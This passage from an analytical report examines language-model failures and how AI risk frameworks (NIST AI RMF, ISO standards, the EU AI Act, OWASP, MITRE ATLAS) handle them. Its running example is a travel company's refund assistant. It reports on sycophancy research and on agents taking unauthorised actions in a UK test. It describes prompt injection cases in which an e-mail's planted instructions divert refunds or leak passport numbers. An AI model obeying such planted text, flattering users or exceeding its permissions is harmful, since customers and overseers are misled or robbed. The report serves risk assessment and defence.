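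In both studies, more sycophancy pushed people towards what they already thought. The results differ on whether people want it, since participants in the second study enjoyed the extra-sycophantic model less, perhaps because the ordinary model was already as agreeable as they liked. A model can also give useful facts about an investment more easily than about a quarrel when it has heard only one side. For now, the case that sycophancy distorts judgement is stronger for personal conflicts than for decisions in general.

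### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them properly. A person may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Pilots and doctors faced this risk long before language models existed.

Fluent text probably makes over-reliance worse. A hurried or ignorant human writer often leaves clues, such as a vague sentence or a wrong term, and readers learn to slow down when they see them. A language model can write an invented airline baggage rule as smoothly as a real one. It can also supply a plausible reason for the rule, which a reviewer may take as evidence that someone has checked it.

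Telling people that a text comes from an AI, for example by labelling it "AI-generated draft", may be a weak safeguard. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute about as much. It had more influence on those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair". The participants were members of the public judging personal disputes, so employees who check refunds for a living might be more careful.

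People are often right to rely on a good model. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the model raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also raised people's confidence, by almost as much in tasks with no correct answer as in tasks with one. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers' work by how confident they say they are.

### Why human review can catch so little

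Human approval is the usual safeguard against a model's mistakes. In the refund assistant example, wrongful refunds cost the company $10,000 a month, and requiring an employee's approval was expected to stop 80% of them, saving $8,000. But suppose the employee reads only 30% of the drafts and approves the rest unread. If she notices 80% of the errors in the drafts she reads, she stops 24% of wrongful refunds (0.3 × 0.8), and the control saves $2,400 a month.

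The company can get a warning from its own records, because a reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of drafts she rejects:

share of errors caught ≤ share of drafts rejected / share of drafts that are wrong

If 2% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer rejects 0.5% of all drafts, she catches at most a quarter of the errors. But a high approval rate does not prove that she is careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of drafts if only one in a thousand were wrong.

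Reviewing an assistant's work gets harder in one respect as the assistant improves. If it makes one error per thousand drafts, an employee who reviews 100 a day encounters an error about once every two working weeks. She gets little practice at recognising errors, and her experience suggests that checking is a waste of time. A larger share of the assistant's errors can therefore reach customers even as it becomes more accurate.

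The most direct test is to plant wrong drafts in the queue, without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many she stops. If she catches 12 out of 50, her true rate is probably between 14% and 37%, which is enough to show that the control isn't stopping four in five. The company must block payment of the planted refunds. No test of the model can replace this one, because two companies with the same assistant and error rate can have very different losses if only one has attentive reviewers.

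A company can also send only the drafts for large or unusual refunds to the reviewer, and require her to enter the fare rule herself before she sees the assistant's recommendation. This takes longer, but she then has her own judgement to compare with the draft.

### Emotional reliance

Some people rely on a model for company or comfort as well as for information. Surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues found that nearly a third of American teenagers talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. The second figure comes from the survey *Singles in America*, so it may not apply to people in couples. Neither figure measures how many people depend on AI or are harmed by it.

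OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, but their work was not yet part of its release process. OpenAI also said that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a lot over the previous year. Users are unlikely to rely emotionally on a refund assistant, but a company that offers a general chat companion would need to follow users over weeks or months, because a test of single replies can't show whether someone has stopped calling friends.

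### When many companies use the same model

Suppose 100 travel companies each use an assistant that has a 1% chance of misstating a new rule on airline compensation. On average, one company will get it wrong. If the assistants' errors are independent, it is extremely unlikely that more than a handful will. If all 100 use the same model and it always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none gets the rule wrong and a 1% chance that they all do.

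For n companies with an error probability p and a correlation ρ between any two companies' errors, the standard deviation of the number that are wrong is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

This is about 1 company when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. The expected number of errors is the same, so a company that calculates only its own expected loss will not notice the difference. Testing the model would not reveal it either, because each company would measure a 1% error rate. A regulator or an insurer would have more reason to worry, since thousands of travellers could lose the same claim at once.

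Real assistants fall somewhere in between. They choose tokens with some randomness, and each company supplies its own instructions and policy pages, so an error about one company's baggage fee should be limited to that company's assistant. Assistants are more likely to share errors when they answer from what the model learned in training.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models might also behave alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They chose 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses to each from every model. As in retrieval, software turned each response into a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of each pair of lists. A score of 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and unrelated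 texts score close to 0.

In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Two models from the same developer, Qwen, wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers look high mainly because of the baseline. The baseline is the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11, but any two sensible metaphors about time will resemble each other more than that. When the critics compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original study.

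This criticism doesn't explain all of the effect. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the critics' pairs with different ideas. The critics also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models compared time to a river. But neither team has a human baseline, and people have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

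Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the text is. They worry that people who keep reading similar output will begin to think alike, but they did not test this, so the effect on society is still conjecture. They also did not measure shared errors, since a metaphor cannot be factually wrong.

Their data suggest one possible cause. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when several responses were about equally good. If a reward model still scores one of them higher, training will favour that response, much as it can favour agreement. The researchers did not test whether this makes models alike.

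Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35% with the most strongly worded prompts. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Similarity between models matters most to the travel company when it uses one model to check another. Suppose each model gets 5% of questions about airline rules wrong. Both are wrong on only 0.25% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they fail on the same questions, in which case the second model catches none of the first model's errors. Buying the checker from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but the company can find out only by giving both models the same questions and counting the ones they both get wrong.

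## Why these failures fit general risk frameworks badly

The travel company now has nine kinds of failure to enter into whatever risk process it uses. Critics often call the general frameworks underspecified on such failures. That complaint can mean three things, each with a different remedy:

- The text doesn't mention the failure, so a company that follows it may never list the failure as a risk. A better list would fix this.
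- The text mentions the failure but gives no measurable criterion, so two companies can both claim to comply with very different error rates. Here the missing piece is a test.
- The text sets a criterion that nobody knows how to meet. This needs either research or a weaker criterion.

### Accuracy and security in the AI RMF

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the AI RMF that describes a trustworthy system, doesn't name hallucination or prompt injection. False output comes under accuracy, which NIST defines, following an international standard, as closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true".

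This definition works better for a credit score than for a letter. The travel company can treat its policy pages as true, so an invented 90-day refund right is inaccurate. But the definition doesn't specify how to score a reply with one false sentence in five, and that choice can change the error rate from 1.5% to 26%. It also has no rule for scoring "I don't know", so a model that guesses can rank above one that abstains, as o4-mini did on SimpleQA.

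NIST usefully adds that companies should pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected use, and document how they tested. A company that followed this advice would not choose its refund assistant from a ranking of models' closed-book answers about law and medicine. However, NIST leaves the exact metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so the AI RMF has a heading that covers hallucination but sets no criterion for it.

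The passage on security is thinner. The common concerns it lists are adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property. A system may be called secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot had permission to read the confidential documents, and the attacker needed no special permission to e-mail an employee. The attacker did make unauthorised use of Copilot, but a security team that checked only log-ins and permissions would have found nothing wrong.

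NIST also says that resilience covers "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model, so a reader who already knows about prompt injection can place it there. But the passage has no equivalent of the advice on accuracy, such as a requirement to state how many attempts the attackers had or whether they adapted. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve, says only that it should evaluate and document security and resilience. A company could do that by trying a few old attacks and recording a 1% success rate.

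NIST knew about part of the problem. In an appendix to the framework, it says that earlier guidance could not, among other things, "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". It also warns that the ground truth for an AI system may not exist or be available.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to the organisation, according to *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025). Dhiman reports that the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, plus an annex of risk sources that includes model drift and lack of explainability. However, listing these sources doesn't give the organisation a way to measure the risk.

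The companion standard ISO/IEC 23894 is supposed to help with this. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) describes it as a set of techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks. With both standards, the travel company has a process and a vocabulary, but it must still decide what counts as a hallucination, how to test for one and what rate to accept. A company that tolerates errors in 5% of replies and one that tolerates 0.1% could both run a process that satisfies an auditor.

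### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most demanding wording. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must therefore set a numerical threshold, which is more than NIST requires, but it can choose both the metric and the threshold.

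Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. No known design rules out prompt injection, so a provider might argue that any attack it cannot prevent falls outside the article. The argument looks weak because mitigation is enough to bring a risk within the article, and a limit on payments mitigates the risk even if the model remains vulnerable to injection.

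Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, says the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. The lawmakers seem to have known that the tests were missing, because the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

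Article 15 requires the systems it covers to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". This fits a stranger's e-mail that diverts a refund, but a customer who injects instructions into his own chat is harder to classify as an unauthorised third party because he has permission to use the assistant. The article also lists AI-specific attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It doesn't name prompt injection, although the last item could include it.

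A court would probably not read "resilient" to mean that no attack ever succeeds, because the Act also calls for security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Nobody could meet such a strict standard with a model that reads e-mails from strangers. But it is unclear how much less a court would require. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, proposes "conceptual tests" for deciding what counts as appropriate mitigation, which suggests that the Act doesn't settle the question.

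### The same assistant with a different purpose

Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies. That purpose includes what the provider says in its sales materials, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose purpose matches none of the uses listed in Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex.

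Issuing refunds isn't among those uses, so the EU's strictest criteria don't apply to the refund assistant, even though it can pay money to strangers. If the company also let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, the assistant would probably be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. That change wouldn't affect how well the malicious e-mail works.

Classifying risk by a system's purpose makes some sense, because a person wrongly refused credit may suffer more than a company that loses $200, and lawmakers cannot examine every chatbot. But the likelihood of prompt injection depends on what a system reads and what it can do, and a list of purposes captures neither very well. Dhiman calls this approach list-based and largely static, and contrasts it with NIST's, in which an organisation assesses each system in its context.

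### Bank guidance

American banks had more developed rules than most companies and based their model validation on SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* argues that generative AI needs more than one validation followed by periodic reviews. It recommends supervising output continuously and making prompts auditable, rather than relying on comparisons between past output and later events.

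The April 2026 revision doesn't settle the question, because the agencies deliberately excluded generative and agentic AI from it. Under the three-way test, the guidance therefore doesn't cover these failures at all. The exclusion is better than a loosely worded rule in one respect, because a bank that reads it cannot treat a conventional validation as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

### Where each failure falls

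The table gives the test results for the AI RMF and the AI Act. "Not named" means neither the term nor an obvious equivalent appears in NIST's trustworthiness chapter or in Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act.

| Failure | Closest wording | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Accuracy, in both texts | No measurable criterion |
| Prompt injection | Adversarial use (AI RMF); attempts by third parties to alter outputs (AI Act) | Not named; nobody can guarantee resilience |
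| Jailbreak | Misuse, in both texts | No measurable criterion |
| Memorised data | Theft of training data (AI RMF); confidentiality attacks (AI Act) | No measurable criterion |
| Poisoned data | Data poisoning, in both texts | Nobody can reliably detect an unknown trigger |
| Untrusted components | Third-party software and data (AI RMF); poisoned pre-trained components (AI Act) | Small, because ordinary software controls cover much of it |
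| Sycophancy | None | Not named |
| Over-reliance | Human-cognitive bias (AI RMF); automation bias (Article 14 of the AI Act) | No measurable criterion |
| Uniform output | Risks that span organisations (AI RMF) | Not named |

General risk frameworks more often lack criteria for a failure than a name for it, and the lack of criteria is probably the more serious problem. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but no release test measured it.

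Over-reliance is different because it has a usable criterion: the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. NIST comes close to this criterion when it suggests collecting data on how often and why people overrule an AI system, but it presents the idea as a subject for research.

### A risk register for the refund assistant

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records each risk, its owner, its likelihood and harm, and the control. The AI RMF's core asks for much the same information. NIST wants organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past experience with similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. The travel company's first attempt might look like this:

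| Risk | Likelihood | Loss per event | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant invents a policy | 4% to 12% of replies | Unknown | Customer service | Check claims against policy pages |
| E-mail diverts a refund | Depends on the attackers | About $200 | Security | Pay only the original card |
| Reply reveals another customer's passport number | Depends on the attackers | Unknown, possibly a fine | Privacy | Give access to one customer's records |
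| Assistant gives in to a customer who argues | Depends on how clear the rule is | Up to $100 without approval | Customer service | Decide eligibility in ordinary code |
| Vendor's update changes any of the above | Unknown until tested | Any of the above | IT | Fix the model version |

The company can fill in the controls fairly easily. Most of the difficulty is in the likelihood column, where it has no single figure to enter.

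Suppose two employees check the same 200 replies for invented policies. One marks 12 as wrong and the other marks 20, but only eight replies are on both lists. They disagree about cases such as a reply that calls an illness "serious" when the policy doesn't define the word. The error rate is 4% (8/200) if a reply counts as wrong only when both employees mark it, and 12% (24/200) if one is enough. At 50,000 conversations a month with one reply each, the company has between 2,000 and 6,000 wrong replies a month.

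The two employees agree on 92% of the replies, which sounds reassuring, but mostly because both approve the great majority. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these grades, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90, or 85.2%, so κ is about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The company can raise κ by writing more precise policies and an answer key, but that takes work and helps only with questions somebody has anticipated.

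The diverted refund has a clear right answer, but its likelihood depends on attackers as well as on the assistant. The company knows how many conversations could produce an accidental error, but attackers decide how many malicious e-mails to send. Suppose 0.5% of those e-mails succeed and each diverted refund costs $200. With 20 such e-mails a month, the expected monthly loss is $20. If criminals start sharing a template that works against travel companies and send 20,000 a month, the expected loss rises to $20,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

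Attack success rates can also change. In CAISI's tests, a new attack raised the rate from 11% to 81%, so a risk register that listed the earlier figure would have understated the new rate by a factor of about seven.

Companies manage the risks of burglary and phishing, which also depend on the criminal's effort. But insurers have decades of burglary claims, while the public record of thefts by prompt injection is very short. Until that record is longer, the company would do better to enter the most an attacker could take in a day than to guess at a probability.

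One defect can also belong in several rows of the register, as the passport number shows. A single planted e-mail might make the assistant misstate a deadline, redirect a refund and disclose another customer's data. Customer service would call that an accuracy problem, the security team an attack and the privacy officer a data breach. If the e-mail causes $3,000 of damage a month, the register will show $9,000 if all three enter the full amount, or nothing if each assumes that somebody else has entered it.

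Separate tests can miss the defect too. The assistant may answer accurately when every e-mail is genuine, the network may be secure, and the database permissions may be correct. NIST warns that addressing each characteristic of trustworthiness individually will not make a system trustworthy, but the core of its framework lists reliability, security and privacy as separate outcomes. A company that divides the work along those lines may have nobody testing the combination. Recording the cause once and listing its effects under it would avoid most of these problems.

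### Split knowledge and moving versions

The owner column is harder to fill in than it looks, because the travel company knows its fare rules but can't retrain the model, and the developer who can retrain it doesn't know those rules. NIST acknowledges that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it, and that a developer's risk metrics may not match a deployer's. A developer's published hallucination rate is therefore a poor substitute for the missing likelihood.

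EU law handles this division by giving developers of general-purpose models separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The provider of a high-risk system must still meet Articles 9 and 15 for the whole system, including a model that someone else built. The provider can test that model from outside but may be unable to find out why it fails.

A vendor's update can make the register out of date even if every figure was right. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.1 in Google's closed-book test. The frameworks anticipate such changes. Article 9 requires a continuous risk-management process throughout a system's life, and NIST recommends that organisations monitor systems in production. But ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits, so an auditor may see only some of the versions customers have used.

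Repeated testing takes a lot of work. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 graded answers each time. If the vendor updates the model six times a year and each answer takes three minutes to grade, the company would spend 900 hours a year grading 18,000 answers. To reduce that work, it can keep using a fixed version for as long as the vendor supports it, or accept a less precise estimate.

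Under the AI RMF, a company can write that it doesn't know in the cells it can't fill, because NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. This is better than inventing a number, but a company can follow the framework faithfully and still have no estimate for its two most important risks. NIST admits that where organisations cannot yet specify how much AI risk to tolerate, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable".

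### The case for general frameworks

None of this proves that NIST should have written a more specific framework. NIST meant the AI RMF to cover face recognition, credit scoring and technologies not yet built. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic", and NIST aimed for a catalogue of outcomes rather than fixed requirements. A company that runs 40 AI systems benefits from one process for all of them.

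NIST intended the details to go into profiles, supplements that apply the framework to one sector or technology. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) already gave large language models as an example of a profile subject. NIST published its generative AI profile 18 months later, with twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. It is therefore somewhat unfair to criticise the general framework for omitting details that were meant for a profile.

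Lists also become outdated quickly. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, but the list of attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, doesn't include the term. The article's general wording about third parties who alter a system's outputs covers indirect injection much more clearly than the list does.

Specific tests can become outdated even faster. If a 2024 law had required agents to resist AgentDojo's standard attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching could have passed, even though adaptive attackers later beat both defences almost every time. Artificial Analysis had to remove questions from its hallucination test within a year, and legislators would struggle to update a legal test that quickly.

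### The case that frameworks should prescribe a method

Huwyler objects that the frameworks "mandate that risk be assessed but do not prescribe how". Irigoyen and colleagues see a need for practical methods to carry out the AI Act's requirements, and note that current approaches often remain theoretical or specific to one field. NIST's stated aims support these criticisms. The appendix that calls the AI RMF non-prescriptive also says that it should offer "taxonomy, terminology, definitions, metrics, and characterizations for AI risk", but NIST provides only the definitions, and no metrics, for hallucination and prompt injection.

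A general framework can prescribe a method. Since 2019, Canada has required federal projects that automate decisions about people to complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe. The answers put a project on one of four levels, and the requirements for the highest include external peer review and live human override. Officials therefore know what to do next, but the questionnaire doesn't produce a failure rate, so it would not fill the empty cells in the travel company's register.

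Huwyler proposes a more quantitative method. An organisation would choose its threats from nine categories, turn them into scenarios, and estimate how often each occurs and what it costs. A computer would then draw from those estimates to simulate many possible years and produce a range of total losses. This is a sensible way to combine risks, and the range would be more informative than a single expected loss.

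But the frequencies have to come from experts and past incidents. Huwyler sorted 133 reported incidents into his categories and found that 61% were misuse, 27% unreliable outputs and 5% supply-chain problems. These percentages don't give the probability of a failure, because nobody knows how many uses of AI produced the reported incidents. If the company guesses that it will receive between 20 and 20,000 malicious e-mails a month, a simulation can produce a detailed chart of losses that is no more reliable than the guess.

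The defenders seem right about lists of attacks and numerical thresholds, which belong in profiles that a standards body can revise quickly. The critics are right about measurement. A general framework could require anyone reporting a hallucination rate to state its denominator, how abstentions were counted and how closely the graders agreed. Anyone reporting an attack success rate could be required to state the number of attempts and whether the attackers knew the defence. Reports of either rate could be required to include the version tested. Those requirements would apply to any language model, and most would suit whatever technology comes next. NIST already did part of this for accuracy when it asked for realistic test sets and documented methods, and it could have done the same for security.

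Neither side has much evidence about results. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left to future work whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. Better reporting rules would not stop a model from following planted instructions, though they would make companies' figures easier to compare.

### The position in late 2026

The January 2023 version of the AI RMF is still current. In June 2026, NIST's framework page showed only that version 1.0 was being revised and had no draft of version 2.0, although some vendors' websites announce one. In August, NIST's online edition still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The specific changes listed there are the deletions the White House ordered, which would not add a test for hallucination or prompt injection.

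NIST has meanwhile continued to develop profiles, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. This is consistent with its original plan, but a concept note contains no finished controls, and this one is unlikely to be meant for a travel company.

The EU has now passed a law postponing the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date for stand-alone systems as 2 August 2026.

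Articles 9 and 15 therefore don't yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The delay gives the Commission and standards bodies more time to develop the benchmarks that Article 15 calls for. If they don't finish by December 2027, a bank that buys a credit assistant may be unable to compare the accuracy figure in its instructions with those of rival products, because each provider will have chosen its own test.

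## Taxonomies written for generative AI

NIST and several security organisations have published lists of risks specific to AI or generative AI. Together, these lists name nearly all of the refund assistant's nine failures, but they seldom give a company a way to show that it has dealt with a particular failure.

### NIST's twelve risks

NIST released the final version of its Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). The profile applies the AI RMF to generative AI in any industry and defines twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse. NIST doesn't mark which risks are new, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on NIST's descriptions.

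| Risk | What it covers | New or worse |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Worse |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence | New |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime | Worse |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | Worse |
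| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Worse |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination and uniform output | Worse |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, automation bias, emotional entanglement | Worse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Worse |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself | Both |
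| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Worse |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Worse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software that nobody has vetted properly | Worse |

Most of the twelve risks NIST lists are old problems that generative AI has made easier to cause or harder to contain. Prompt injection is one of the few new kinds of problem, but NIST puts it under information security, along with phishing and malware, instead of giving it its own heading. A company that copied the twelve headings into its risk register would have a single row for a criminal who writes malware with a chatbot and a stranger who diverts a refund through a prompt injection in an e-mail, although the two need different controls.

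The profile fills two of the three naming gaps that the AI RMF left. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and it covers uniform output under homogenisation, warning that a widely reused model can become a single point of failure. But none of its twelve definitions mentions sycophancy. The closest, human-AI configuration, covers people who trust a system too much or too little, but not a system that changes a correct answer when a customer complains.

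### Whether a company could tell that it had complied

The profile suggests actions for each part of the AI RMF that it covers and tags each action with the risks it addresses. One action for confabulation is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch.

Suppose the travel company checks 20 of the refund assistant's citations before launch, and all of them support its replies. The company has done what NIST suggests, but if 5% of all the assistant's citations were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors 36% of the time. A company could also say it had verified its citations after checking only that each link opened, but that check would miss every citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

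For prompt injection, the profile's suggested action is red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The action lists prompt injection as one example of an attack, but doesn't specify how many attempts testers should make, whether they should plant text in e-mails or type it themselves, or whether they may adapt to the defences. In CAISI's tests of one agent, the attack success rate was 11% or 81% depending on those choices, so two companies could both follow the action honestly and report very different results.

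In both cases a company can tell that it has done the work, but not whether the result is good enough. NIST covers that in a separate action, which is to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deciding whether to deploy. The organisation chooses the thresholds. NIST tags this action with confabulation but not information security, so a company searching the tables for help with prompt injection might miss it.

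Other actions would make a company's figures more believable. NIST suggests choosing testers who did not help to develop the model, recording the instructions given to red-teamers, keeping an inventory of model versions, and explaining why any unmeasured risk cannot be measured. These partly supply the reporting rules that the general framework lacks, but they are spread over 35 pages of tables. Because not every action applies to every organisation, a company can also omit the inconvenient ones without much explanation.

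At least one action is easy to check. Organisations are meant to measure how often they carry out the recommendations that follow from security tests and incidents. If testers recommend ten changes and the company makes eight, the rate is 80%. This is some evidence of the company's diligence, but an assistant could still be vulnerable after all ten changes.

### What NIST left out of the profile

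NIST drew on a public working group that limited itself to four "primary considerations": governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. Content provenance means tracing where a text or image came from and who has altered it. This choice of topics affected the balance of the suggested actions. Of the nine actions for evaluating security and resilience, three concern the provenance or authenticity of content, such as the reliability of watermarks, and only one mentions prompt injection. Watermarks may help a newspaper identify a fake photograph, but they would not protect the refund assistant from a malicious e-mail.

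NIST also limited the profile to risks that had evidence at the time, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This limit is reasonable for practical guidance, but NIST applied it inconsistently. It listed weapons first even though the research it cited had found that models at the time gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. None of the twelve risks is about an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's help.

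There is now evidence for that risk. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this figure does not measure how often products on sale fail. NIST has said future updates may add risks, and this would be an obvious one to include.

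The twelve risks in the profile are hard to separate, as one of its footnotes shows. The footnote groups them under three broader headings: malfunctions of the model, misuse by people, and risks to society. Data privacy appears under all three. That makes some sense, because a model that prints a memorised telephone number has malfunctioned, a thief who extracts the number has misused the model, and collecting personal data from millions of people affects society. Listing human-AI configuration only under misuse is odder, since an employee who approves refunds without reading them is careless rather than malicious.

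Much of the overlap arises because NIST names some risks after what happens, some after what is harmed and some after where the problem starts. If someone tampers with the connector to the company's e-mail system and it leaks passport numbers, that one event fits three of the twelve risks because it starts in the value chain, breaches security and harms privacy.

### One malicious e-mail in five lists

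Security specialists maintain their own lists, which differ mainly in what they classify. For example, a stranger's e-mail that diverts a refund falls into a different category in each list.

| List | What it sorts | Where the e-mail belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications (2025) | Vulnerabilities | Prompt injection, and excessive agency |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Vulnerabilities | Agent goal hijack |
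| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Indirect prompt injection, as one step of several |
| NIST's attack taxonomy (2025) | Attackers' goals | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity |
| NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes | Spread over several outcomes |

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. The list also includes excessive agency, meaning that a system has more permissions or freedom than its job requires. The diverted refund depends on both weaknesses, because the model follows the instructions in the e-mail and the payment tool accepts any card. The distinction helps programmers, who can restrict the payment tool even though nobody can make the model immune to prompt injection. OWASP's separate list for agents describes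 prompt injection as hijacking an agent's goal and treats poisoned memory as a distinct vulnerability.

A top ten is easy to remember, but its order reflects the contributors' general view of what matters, not how likely an attack on the travel company's own assistant is.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attackers' techniques in ATLAS. The catalogue treats indirect prompt injection as a technique that attackers combine with others. For example, a thief might find a booking number, send an e-mail containing instructions for an AI assistant, wait for the assistant to retrieve it and then use the assistant's payment tool. A security team can look for the step that is easiest to block or detect. Hallucination matters in ATLAS only where an attacker can exploit it, as with invented software package names, so a refund policy that an assistant makes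 up without an attacker's involvement does not fit naturally in the catalogue.

NIST's own attack taxonomy starts from what the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks on generative AI into five classes, and prompt injection appears in four of them:

- **Availability:** a web page sends an assistant into a task that never ends.
- **Integrity:** an e-mail makes the refund assistant pay the wrong card.
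- **Privacy:** an e-mail makes it reveal another customer's passport number.
- **Misuse:** a user gets it to explain how to forge a medical certificate.

The fifth class is supply chain attacks. Indirect injection has a separate entry, which appears under the first three goals but not under misuse, probably because misuse is usually the aim of the person typing the prompt. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes misuse as getting around a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

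Sorting by goal shows that one technique can cause several kinds of damage, which a single entry called "prompt injection" tends to hide, but it also makes double counting more likely. Vassilev and colleagues give prompt injection the same identification number under every goal, so a company can use that number to count each attack once and list its effects separately.

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks and expressly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. It also does not recommend how much risk to tolerate. SC Media notes that the taxonomy's new section on evaluation acknowledges that reliable benchmarks for defences are lacking. A company can therefore use the taxonomy to name the attack on its refund assistant precisely, but the taxonomy does not set a test that a defence must pass.

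In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. NIST asked for comments by 18 December. The draft refers to "SI" systems because an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. Companies looking for guidance now have to search for both terms.

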